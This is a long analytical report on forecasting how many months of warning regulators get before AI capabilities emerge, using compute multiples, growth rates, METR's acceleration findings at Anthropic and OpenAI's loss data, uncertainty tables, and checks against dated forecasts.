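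Snell and colleagues predict when a model will be able to do a task without fine-tuning, but some of the small models they fine-tuned can already do it. Anyone who has the examples and can fine-tune the model can therefore get the ability now, and the fourfold horizon applies only to people who rely on a prompt. A regulator worried about misuse of open-weight models should look at when the ability emerges with fine-tuning, which the same experiments show.

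Another approach is to publish two forecasts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives low and high predictions for agents on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The low predictions assume that the agent's tools, prompts and scaffolding are unoptimised, and the high ones assume that they are optimised. These forecasts are based on release dates instead of compute, but a compute-based forecaster could also publish two curves, and the gap between them would show how much known techniques can shorten the horizon.

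None of this covers a technique that nobody has invented. A forecaster in early 2024 could have fine-tuned test models on worked solutions, but would not have known how to train a model like o1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new class of training recipe could raise the best attainable scores at every level of compute. Their method would detect this only after developers had released new models that beat the old estimate too often.

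A forecaster who tests an existing technique on small models may also see no benefit and leave it out of the forecast. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques start to work only once models are large enough, and that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. If no existing model can do a task without a given technique, there is no C′ to measure, so the forecaster has to borrow a compute-equivalent gain from a similar task and hope that it carries over.

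Someone outside the developer could find the missing technique. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, and found that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much as pretraining. At that rate, anyone with access to the parameters of a model of GPT-4's size, or to a service for fine-tuning it, could improve the model with less than $5,000 of compute.

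### Compute at the time of use

Users can also get more from a finished model by using more computation on each problem, for example by letting it reason for longer or generating many answers and keeping the best. AlphaCode generated a large number of candidate programs for every problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten of the rest. Its 300-million-parameter version with a million candidates solved more problems than its 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in candidates improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

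Generating a million programs per problem is expensive for a service with millions of users but cheap for someone who needs a single success. At 500 tokens per program, it takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a two-thousandth of the compute used to train the small model. An attacker looking for one flaw in a widely used program might gladly spend that much compute. Determined users therefore get the ability first, and it becomes common later as the cost per answer falls.

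Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. AlphaCode could run its programs against tests, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, but nobody can quickly check a thousand proposals for a laboratory procedure. On such tasks, the gain from repeated attempts will be much smaller unless someone trains a reliable verifier.

A forecast that a model will be able to do a task is incomplete without a budget for that task. The same model might fail on one attempt, succeed once in a thousand attempts, and succeed every time with an hour of reasoning, so the date when regulators face the capability depends on the budget. Forecasters can state the number of attempts, the tools and the cost per task they assume, and repeat the forecast for a user willing to spend a thousand times more.

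## When progress speeds up or slows down

Every conversion from a compute multiple to months so far has assumed a constant growth rate until the capability arrives. Figures that OpenAI and METR published in November 2026 suggest that progress has recently sped up at OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, a forecaster who still uses the average growth rate of earlier years will overestimate the warning time. The forecaster could also underestimate it, because growth in compute may slow towards the end of the decade.

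### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

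Suppose forecasters had located an emergence point 0.05 below the loss of OpenAI's best model on this text. OpenAI would need 0.05 / 0.022 = 2.27 years, or about 27 months, to reach it at the earlier rate, and 0.05 / 0.156 = 0.32 years, or just under four months, at the later rate. If the forecasters had published a year before the break, the loss would have fallen by 0.022 in that year and by the remaining 0.028 in a little over two months. The ability would have arrived after about 14 months, roughly half the 27 months they had forecast. These times are calculated from the two published rates, and nobody has located a real emergence point on OpenAI's text.

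OpenAI published the series nine months after the break, so outsiders would have learned of the change too late to correct such a forecast. At the faster rate, the loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, more than twice the gap in the example.

The earlier rate is also an average of uneven progress, with a large drop in loss followed by a long plateau. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a fall that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. OpenAI made that gain between two successive models and then, apart from GPT-4.5, improved very little until GPT-5.2.

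How steep the recent fall looks also depends on how one draws the trend line. METR now puts the acceleration at roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the series may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it shouldn't affect the fall since early 2026. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small.

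Loss can fall seven times faster without capabilities arriving seven times sooner. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Improvements of this kind raise benchmark scores but barely change the base model's loss. OpenAI may have relied mostly on them until 2025 and then gained more from pretraining. That would bend the loss curve while leaving the capability curve fairly straight. This hypothesis fits the large gap in scores between GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly the same loss.

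A forecaster who has identified the loss at which a capability emerges therefore needs the new rate. This series is of little use to a forecaster who expects a capability to come mainly from reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's capability scores

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff members.

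The main public evidence of faster progress is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a forecast that gave ten months of warning at the old rate gives 5.3 months at 1.9 times that rate, and between 3.3 and 7.7 months across METR's wider range.

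Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which reasonable analysis of the benchmarks METR uses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR suggests the drop may occur because Anthropic's scores understate how good its earlier models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

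The estimated speed-up also depends heavily on where the faster period begins. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Claude Mythos Preview, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the break is placed at Opus 4.5. If the break is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second figure rests on a gain of about 8 points in the two months before Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so relying on it means treating one large jump as a lasting rate.

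Anthropic's models may have jumped in capability and then improved at a faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit a jump with no change in pace afterwards. In his view, the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone with access only to public models could easily have missed part of the acceleration.

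Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. It adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The estimate of about twofold deserves weight because METR saw far more than anyone else outside the company, but it is still one team's judgement.

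Experts had not expected the change. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team did not expect substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic may also have recognised the change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

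### Why the pace may have risen

For a forecast, the cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because some causes would keep raising the growth rate and others would run out.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, tentatively about 80%, to AI that helps with AI research, though it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which better models do more research work, which increases the total research effort and so produces better models. If this loop is the main cause of the acceleration, the growth rate should keep rising as models improve, even if compute grows no faster. Other laboratories should also speed up once they have similarly strong models.

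Each link in that loop could be weak. Researchers need compute to run experiments, so extra AI labour may help less and less. Davidson thinks the doubled pace counts against the most extreme version of this view, in which extra labour barely helps. That evidence doesn't test a milder version in which compute caps progress at several times today's pace, or show whether progress would slow without larger training runs to make new scale-dependent algorithms useful. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concludes that the question "could still go either way".

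A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of improvements and unused compute. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, its new base model of around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements together and use compute that it had bought but not yet put into a successful large run. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2, which is long enough for another large run, since outsiders usually expect one to take three or four months. If this explanation is right, the loss should keep falling quickly only until OpenAI has used up the stored improvements and spare compute, and then the rate should drop back towards its long-run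 average.

The third candidate is reinforcement learning, which may have sped up progress at different laboratories at different times. A recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, compares the best scores of individual companies. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Because OpenAI then led the field, the industry's trend also steepened. Epoch AI puts it at 14 ECI points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Anthropic's rate did not change this way in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. To nostalgebraist, this looks like the same one-time speed-up a year later, since each company has doubled its pace only once.

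If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace without accelerating further, and a laboratory that adopts large-scale reinforcement learning late should speed up once in the same way. The higher pace might not last. Developers can expand reinforcement learning quickly while it uses a small part of their training compute, but once it uses most of that compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

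No single explanation covers both companies' data well. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so it cannot explain the fall in OpenAI's base-model loss. The backlog can explain that fall, and it also fits the difference between the companies before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's decline then sped up less clearly than OpenAI's. If AI assistance were the whole cause, the two bends would probably be more similar, since both companies have strong coding models.

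The backlog does little to explain Anthropic's faster gains in AECI. AI assistance and reinforcement learning are more likely explanations, though the timing counts against reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already scored 7.6 points more than its predecessor at the same loss, so Anthropic was benefiting from post-training well before late 2025. But nostalgebraist could answer that the company only later applied reinforcement learning at large scale. METR's team saw internal figures on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the faster gains to AI assistance, which is a reason to favor its view, but the figures that would settle the question are not public.

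Results over the next year should distinguish these accounts. If the backlog account is right, OpenAI's loss curve will flatten; if the reinforcement learning account is right, AECI will keep rising in a straight line; and if the AI-driven research account is right, AECI will curve upwards. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects another burst of algorithmic advances as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If progress comes in bursts, a forecaster who has just seen one may mistake it for the start of a permanent acceleration.

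### If the growth rate keeps rising

Suppose effective compute is initially growing 15-fold a year, from fivefold growth in training compute and a threefold gain in efficiency. The warning-time formula uses the logarithm of that factor as the growth rate, r₀ = ln(15) = 2.71. Now suppose the rate doubles every year, so that after t years it is r₀ · 2ᵗ. Doubling the rate squares the yearly factor, so by the end of the first year effective compute is growing at a pace of 225-fold a year. Over that whole year, it has grown about 50-fold.

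The forecast falls due when the growth accumulated since the start equals ln(N):

r₀ · (2ᵗ − 1) / ln(2) = ln(N)

Solving for t gives

warning time in years = log₂(1 + ln(2) · T), where T = ln(N) / r₀

T is the warning time in years under constant growth, so this formula can correct any earlier estimate. The table gives the results for several compute multiples.

| Compute multiple | Warning at a constant 15× a year | Warning if the growth rate doubles every year | Share of warning lost |
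|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1 months | 5.3 months | 14% |
| 100 | 20.4 months | 13.5 months | 34% |
| 1,000 | 30.6 months | 17.6 months | 42% |
| 10,000 | 40.8 months | 21.0 months | 49% |

Acceleration shortens the warning from long forecasts more than from short ones because the growth rate takes time to rise. A fourfold forecast comes due after about five months, when the rate is only about a third higher than at the start. By the time a 100-fold forecast comes due, the rate has more than doubled, so the last stretch of growth takes less than half as long as it would have at the starting rate. When the warning is short, the time lost grows roughly with the square of T, so doubling the warning makes the loss about four times as large.

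Better forecasting methods also add less warning time when progress speeds up. With constant growth, extending a forecast from 100-fold to 10,000-fold adds 20 months of warning. If the growth rate doubles every year, it adds only seven and a half months. In that case, even a 10,000-fold forecast would not give enough warning to a regulator who needs two years.

For short forecasts, a wrong starting growth rate causes a larger error than overlooking future acceleration. If the growth rate has already doubled and the forecaster doesn't know it, a fourfold multiple gives 3.1 months of warning instead of 6.1. If the rate doubles over the next year, overlooking that change overstates the warning by less than one month. A forecaster with a fourfold horizon should therefore spend more effort measuring the current rate than predicting how it will change.

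A rate that doubles every year is an illustration. METR's estimate for Anthropic amounts to roughly one doubling, which doesn't establish a trend. If a backlog or the arrival of reinforcement learning caused that doubling, the rate may not double again.

If progress slows so that the growth rate halves every year from the same starting point, a fourfold forecast gives 7.6 months of warning instead of 6.1. Total growth then levels off at about 50-fold, so it never reaches a 100-fold forecast. Small differences in how the growth rate changes can therefore determine whether the warning period lasts just over a year or never ends.

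### If compute growth slows

In 2025, Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes with 50% accuracy. Between 2019 and 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

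dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After some months of adjustment, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore increases the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14.

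Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within groups. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, perhaps because the largest models had too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. It supports the link from compute to capability but does not test the assumption that experiments alone drive algorithmic progress.

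The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If they must succeed on 80% of such tasks instead of half, the delay is seven years. That stricter milestone would have come later even without the slowdown, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. Slowdowns, like speedups, therefore affect long forecasts more than short ones.

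These delays depend heavily on the assumption that extra researchers, human or artificial, can't make up for missing compute. The researchers say this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself ever faster without more hardware. They also sketch a version that includes human labour, and the main result still holds if growth in the research workforce slows along with growth in compute. But AI labour might well keep growing when compute growth slows, since better models can do more research on the same chips.

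METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence against the assumption. In this model, the pace of progress can double lastingly only if compute grows faster, and METR is confident that training compute did not supply that growth. Experimental compute could have, as Davidson allows, so the findings do not refute the model. But they make it risky to promise a regulator several extra years on the grounds that chip supply will tighten.

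The assumption about algorithmic progress considerably changes the warning time in the earlier example. If the growth rate of training compute halves, the yearly factor falls from 5 to √5, or about 2.2. A fourfold forecast then gives 12.3 months of warning instead of 6.1 if algorithmic progress slows in proportion, but only 8.7 months if efficiency still triples every year. For a 100-fold forecast, the corresponding figures are 41 and 29 months. If growth in training compute stops completely, the fourfold capability never arrives if algorithmic progress stops too, and arrives after 15 months if efficiency keeps tripling every year.

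A slowdown that begins in 2028 would come too late to lengthen the shortest forecasts. At 15-fold growth a year, a fourfold forecast made in December 2026 reaches its target in mid-2027, and a 100-fold forecast reaches its target around August 2028. Faster progress before the slowdown would also shorten the delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated, because models would pass more of the milestones while compute was still growing quickly.

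## The combined estimate in months

At recent rates of progress, a forecast that covers a fourfold increase in compute gives roughly four to six months of warning. Growth in training compute alone would give ten months, but better algorithms, data and post-training make the capability arrive sooner. The table applies the warning-time formula, ln(N) / ln(g), to four compute multiples, where g now means yearly growth in effective compute. The figures are in months and were calculated for this report.

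| Compute multiple | 5× a year | 15× a year | 30× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 51.5 | 30.6 | 24.4 | 21.2 |

The 5× column counts only training compute. The other columns multiply it by estimated yearly efficiency gains of 3× (Whitfill and colleagues), 6× (Ho and colleagues) and 10× (Ho's later essay for Epoch AI). All three estimates already include most gains from post-training, so the table has no separate factor for it. The table assumes a constant pace of progress. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, every warning is half as long.

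Forecasters have predicted performance across a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in compute only on tasks at which smaller models already had some success. For an ability that no model has yet shown, the longest demonstrated forecast covers about a fourfold increase. A regulator worried about a new danger therefore has two to six months of warning, unless training methods stop improving.

### Which errors matter most

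Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, and one forecaster thinks software improves twofold a year while another thinks it improves fiftyfold. Their combined annual growth factors are 10 and 250, which give warnings of 7.2 and 3.0 months for a fourfold forecast. The warnings differ much less than the 25-fold gap between the software estimates because the formula uses the logarithm of the growth factor, and ln(10) is 2.3 while ln(250) is 5.5. The disagreement about software therefore matters only for responses that take between about three and seven months. A response that takes a year would be late under either estimate, and one that takes two months would be in time.

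An error in the compute multiple can change the warning time more than an error in the growth rate. At 15-fold annual growth, a forecast that an ability will emerge at four times current compute gives 6.1 months of warning. If growth turns out to be 30-fold, the warning falls by a fifth, to 4.9 months. If the ability instead emerges at twice current compute, the warning falls by half. For a thousandfold forecast, doubling the growth factor again shortens the warning by a fifth, but halving the multiple shortens it by only a tenth. Small proportional errors in the two matter equally when the compute multiple N equals the annual growth factor g, which is when the warning is exactly one year. For shorter warnings, it is more useful to locate the emergence point accurately than to refine the growth rate.

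The logarithm gives no protection if the pace itself doubles, because ln(g) then doubles too.

### From an estimate to a probability

A central estimate of six months does not tell a laboratory whether a five-month plan is safe. For that it needs the probability that the warning will exceed its required time, T. The response is in time if the logarithm of the multiple at which the ability really emerges is larger than T · ln(g). If both logarithms are uncertain, independent and normally distributed, the chance of being in time is

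P = Φ( (ln(N) − T · r) / √(s² + T² · u²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the central estimate of ln(g), u is the uncertainty in ln(g), and s is the uncertainty in the logarithm of the true multiple, both as standard deviations. T is in years.

In tests by Snell and colleagues, the typical (root-mean-square) error at the four longest horizons was a factor of 2, converting at 4.6 times the compute per 0.1 nats. This suggests that s is ln(2), or 0.69. The two growth estimates both assume that training compute grows fivefold a year, with Epoch AI's 90% interval of four to six. The slower estimate multiplies this by a threefold efficiency gain, with an illustrative 80% interval of 1.5 to 6. The faster estimate instead uses Ho's guess of a tenfold gain, with Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50. The central estimates are therefore 15-fold and 50-fold growth a year, with u equal to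 0.55 and 1.26 respectively.

| Required time | Fourfold forecast, slower view | Fourfold forecast, faster view | Hundredfold forecast, slower view | Hundredfold forecast, faster view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 6 months | 52% | 27% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 12 months | 7% | 4% | 98% | 68% |
| 18 months | under 1% | 1% | 69% | 27% |

A response that only just fits within the central estimate has about an even chance of finishing in time. On the slower view, a fourfold forecast gives 6.1 months, and a six-month response has a 52% chance of finishing in time. A three-month response would still be late about one time in six.

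These probabilities are probably too high. The factor-of-2 error comes from four tasks, measured at horizons where the fit had succeeded. Some of those fits missed by far more when one more checkpoint was withheld. Applying the same error to a hundredfold forecast is also optimistic, because errors usually grow the further ahead a forecast reaches. The model also has no term for the sudden arrival of a new technique, such as reasoning models.

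### The cost of a wrong alarm

How sure a regulator should be before acting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. For example, a regulator might track 100 dangerous abilities, 20 of which will arrive within the year. Preparing for one costs $2 million, and being unprepared for one that arrives costs $50 million. With a strict standard of evidence, the regulator prepares for 12 of the 20 and for 4 that don't arrive. The 16 preparations and the 8 arrivals it is unprepared for cost $432 million in total. With a looser standard, it prepares for 18 of the 20 and for 30 that don't arrive. The total falls to $196 million, even though most of the preparations are for abilities that don't arrive.

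If each preparation costs $20 million, the strict standard is less expensive, at $720 million compared with $1,060 million. The break-even cost is about $9.4 million per preparation. For a single ability, a regulator should prepare when the probability of needing the response exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. This threshold is 4% when preparation costs $2 million and 40% when it costs $20 million. A regulator can therefore act on weak forecasts if the first steps are cheap, such as drafting a test or hiring a specialist, but should demand stronger forecasts before halting a product.

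Real alarms can be about as unreliable as the looser standard in this example. Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scores could reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. On real data, it showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just under the alarm threshold of 2. The researchers recommend such a detector only as a prompt for further investigation, which seems right, since investigating takes little effort. The delay is harder to accept, because two to three months is about half the warning that a fourfold forecast gives.

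### How far a forecast must reach

Someone who already knows the required time can run the formula backwards. The multiple needed for T years of warning is

N = gᵀ

| Required time | 5× a year | 15× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| 12 months | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 18 months | 11 | 58 | 350 |
| 24 months | 25 | 225 | 2,500 |

Eighteen months of warning requires a forecast horizon of about 11-fold if only training compute grows, 58-fold at 15-fold growth a year, and 350-fold at 50-fold growth a year. The longest horizon that Snell and colleagues reached was 4.3-fold, which is too short in all three cases. The three required horizons give an even chance that the warning comes in time. For an 80% chance, given the uncertainties above, the horizon would have to be about 145-fold on the slower view and 1,900-fold on the faster one.

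OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, so forecasts can reach that far when smaller models already solve some of the problems. A body that needs 18 months of warning might get it by watching for partial success at component skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, instead of waiting for evidence about the whole attack. It would then have to judge how those skills combine, which no scaling law covers.

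### Checking the estimate against dated trends

Forecasters can also estimate the number of months without using compute, by plotting scores against release dates and extending the line.

Ho and colleagues found that the best capability score rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). In their model, fourfold compute adds 0.168 · ln(4), or 0.23 units. At the measured pace, the leading models gain that much in 5.1 months (4.2 to 6.2 months across the interval). The two methods agree well, since the conversion table gives 4.3 to 6.1 months for growth of 15-fold to 50-fold a year. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Epoch AI made this comparison.

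The agreement is partly circular, because the sixfold efficiency estimate comes from the same scores. But the implied growth in training compute can be checked against a separate estimate. A rise of 0.55 units a year implies that effective compute grows 26-fold a year. Dividing by the efficiency gain of about 6 leaves 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute. This falls within Epoch AI's direct estimate of four- to sixfold, which uses no benchmark scores.

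The comparison depends on the weakest estimate in the model, 0.168. Four times the compute is equivalent to only 3.6 months of progress with the value from the LLaMA 3.1 models (0.12), and to 6 months with the LLaMA 2 value (0.20).

### A dated forecast and what happened

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how well agents would do on three tests a year later. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

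The researchers forecast test scores from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models against release date, then fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to test score, using every model they had tested. Extending the line gives a future rating, and the curve converts it into a score. Their forecasts for January 2026 appear below with the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is the source of those best scores and also gives the median predictions of 421 survey participants.

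| Test | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, optimised agent | Median human forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best scores should be compared with the forecasts for optimised agents. On that comparison, the method's forecast was 6 percentage points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low on Cybench. Its RE-Bench forecast was far too low, but the researchers had data only from lightly optimised agents, and the final score covers five of the seven problems. Survey respondents were about as accurate as the fitted curves on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and much more accurate on RE-Bench.

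The errors look larger in months. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, 22 months after the forecast. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 1.13, came out in November 2025, about nine months after the forecast. Anyone who had planned on 22 months would have had less than half that time. The 95% interval contained the true date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to plan around.

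Simple agents also reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified at least 16 months earlier than the researchers predicted. The forecast date was January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that by 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% with Mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. The researchers predicted that optimised agents would reach 90% in March 2026, and models did pass that score between the end of 2025 and September 2026.

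Pimpale and colleagues had warned of this kind of error. They fitted almost all their curves to models from before the rise of reasoning models, and said training models to reason might make progress faster than forecast. But dated forecasts can also overestimate progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the best actual score as 74.5%.

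Survey respondents found dangers harder to predict than test scores. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI found that many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

### The trend break of 2024

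Extrapolating by date is reliable only if the trend holds, and in 2024 the trend changed. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the best scores on its capability index and found that the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024. If a regulator in early 2024 was concerned about a level 15 points above the best model, they would have expected 22 months of warning based on the old slope, but less than 12 at the new one.

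Nobody could have identified the break at the time, since even with data up to December 2025, the 90% interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues also tested what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the trend as it stood then. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year, when every model that set a new record was a reasoning model. They had deliberately chosen the least favourable starting date, so the small error is somewhat reassuring for forecasts a year ahead.

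The same change appears in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents attempt each task six times, and a fitted curve relates their success to the time a human takes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon has doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, but every 130.8 days since 2023. An eightfold increase requires three doublings, which would take 19 months at the whole-record rate or 13 months at the rate since 2023.

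The choice of tests also affects the trend. METR's earlier set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and the larger set that replaced it gave 131 days, though the estimate for the whole record hardly changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence, argues that a predicted date means little unless the observations are comparable and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the measuring instrument.

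A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how quickly such a line can prove wrong. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 to allow for a faster recent pace. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, because METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The two models came out two and a half months apart, but going from five hours to 12 should have taken eight months at the long-run rate and more than five at the faster one.

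However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its lower end is barely above the estimate for the previous model, so the measurement alone was consistent with almost no change. METR had run short of tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) doubts that researchers can easily extend the scale beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks with human completion times, and suggests that human time may not be the best label for difficulty.

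Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks and found continued exponential growth where a computer can check the result. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, although the best attempts had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

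Forecasting when AI will reach a given capability requires both a growth rate and a current level, and the rate is better established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 131 days, an error that large moves a predicted date by about five months, which is as long as the whole warning from a fourfold forecast.

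The gap between tests and ordinary work is larger still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from capability scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons on real work doubled as fast as METR's, they would reach the extrapolated level 22 or 23 months later. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. The correction should probably be smaller for writing malicious software, which an attacker can check by running it, than for planning a long laboratory project.

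### Choosing between a date and a multiple

Pimpale and colleagues compared the two forecasting methods on 38 models and six standard tests. They fitted each method to older models and checked it on newer ones. The table gives each method's typical error in predicting the scores of the best models at the time, where 0.1 means ten percentage points. The summary score in the last row combines several tests.

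| Route to the prediction | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the test score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through a summary score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

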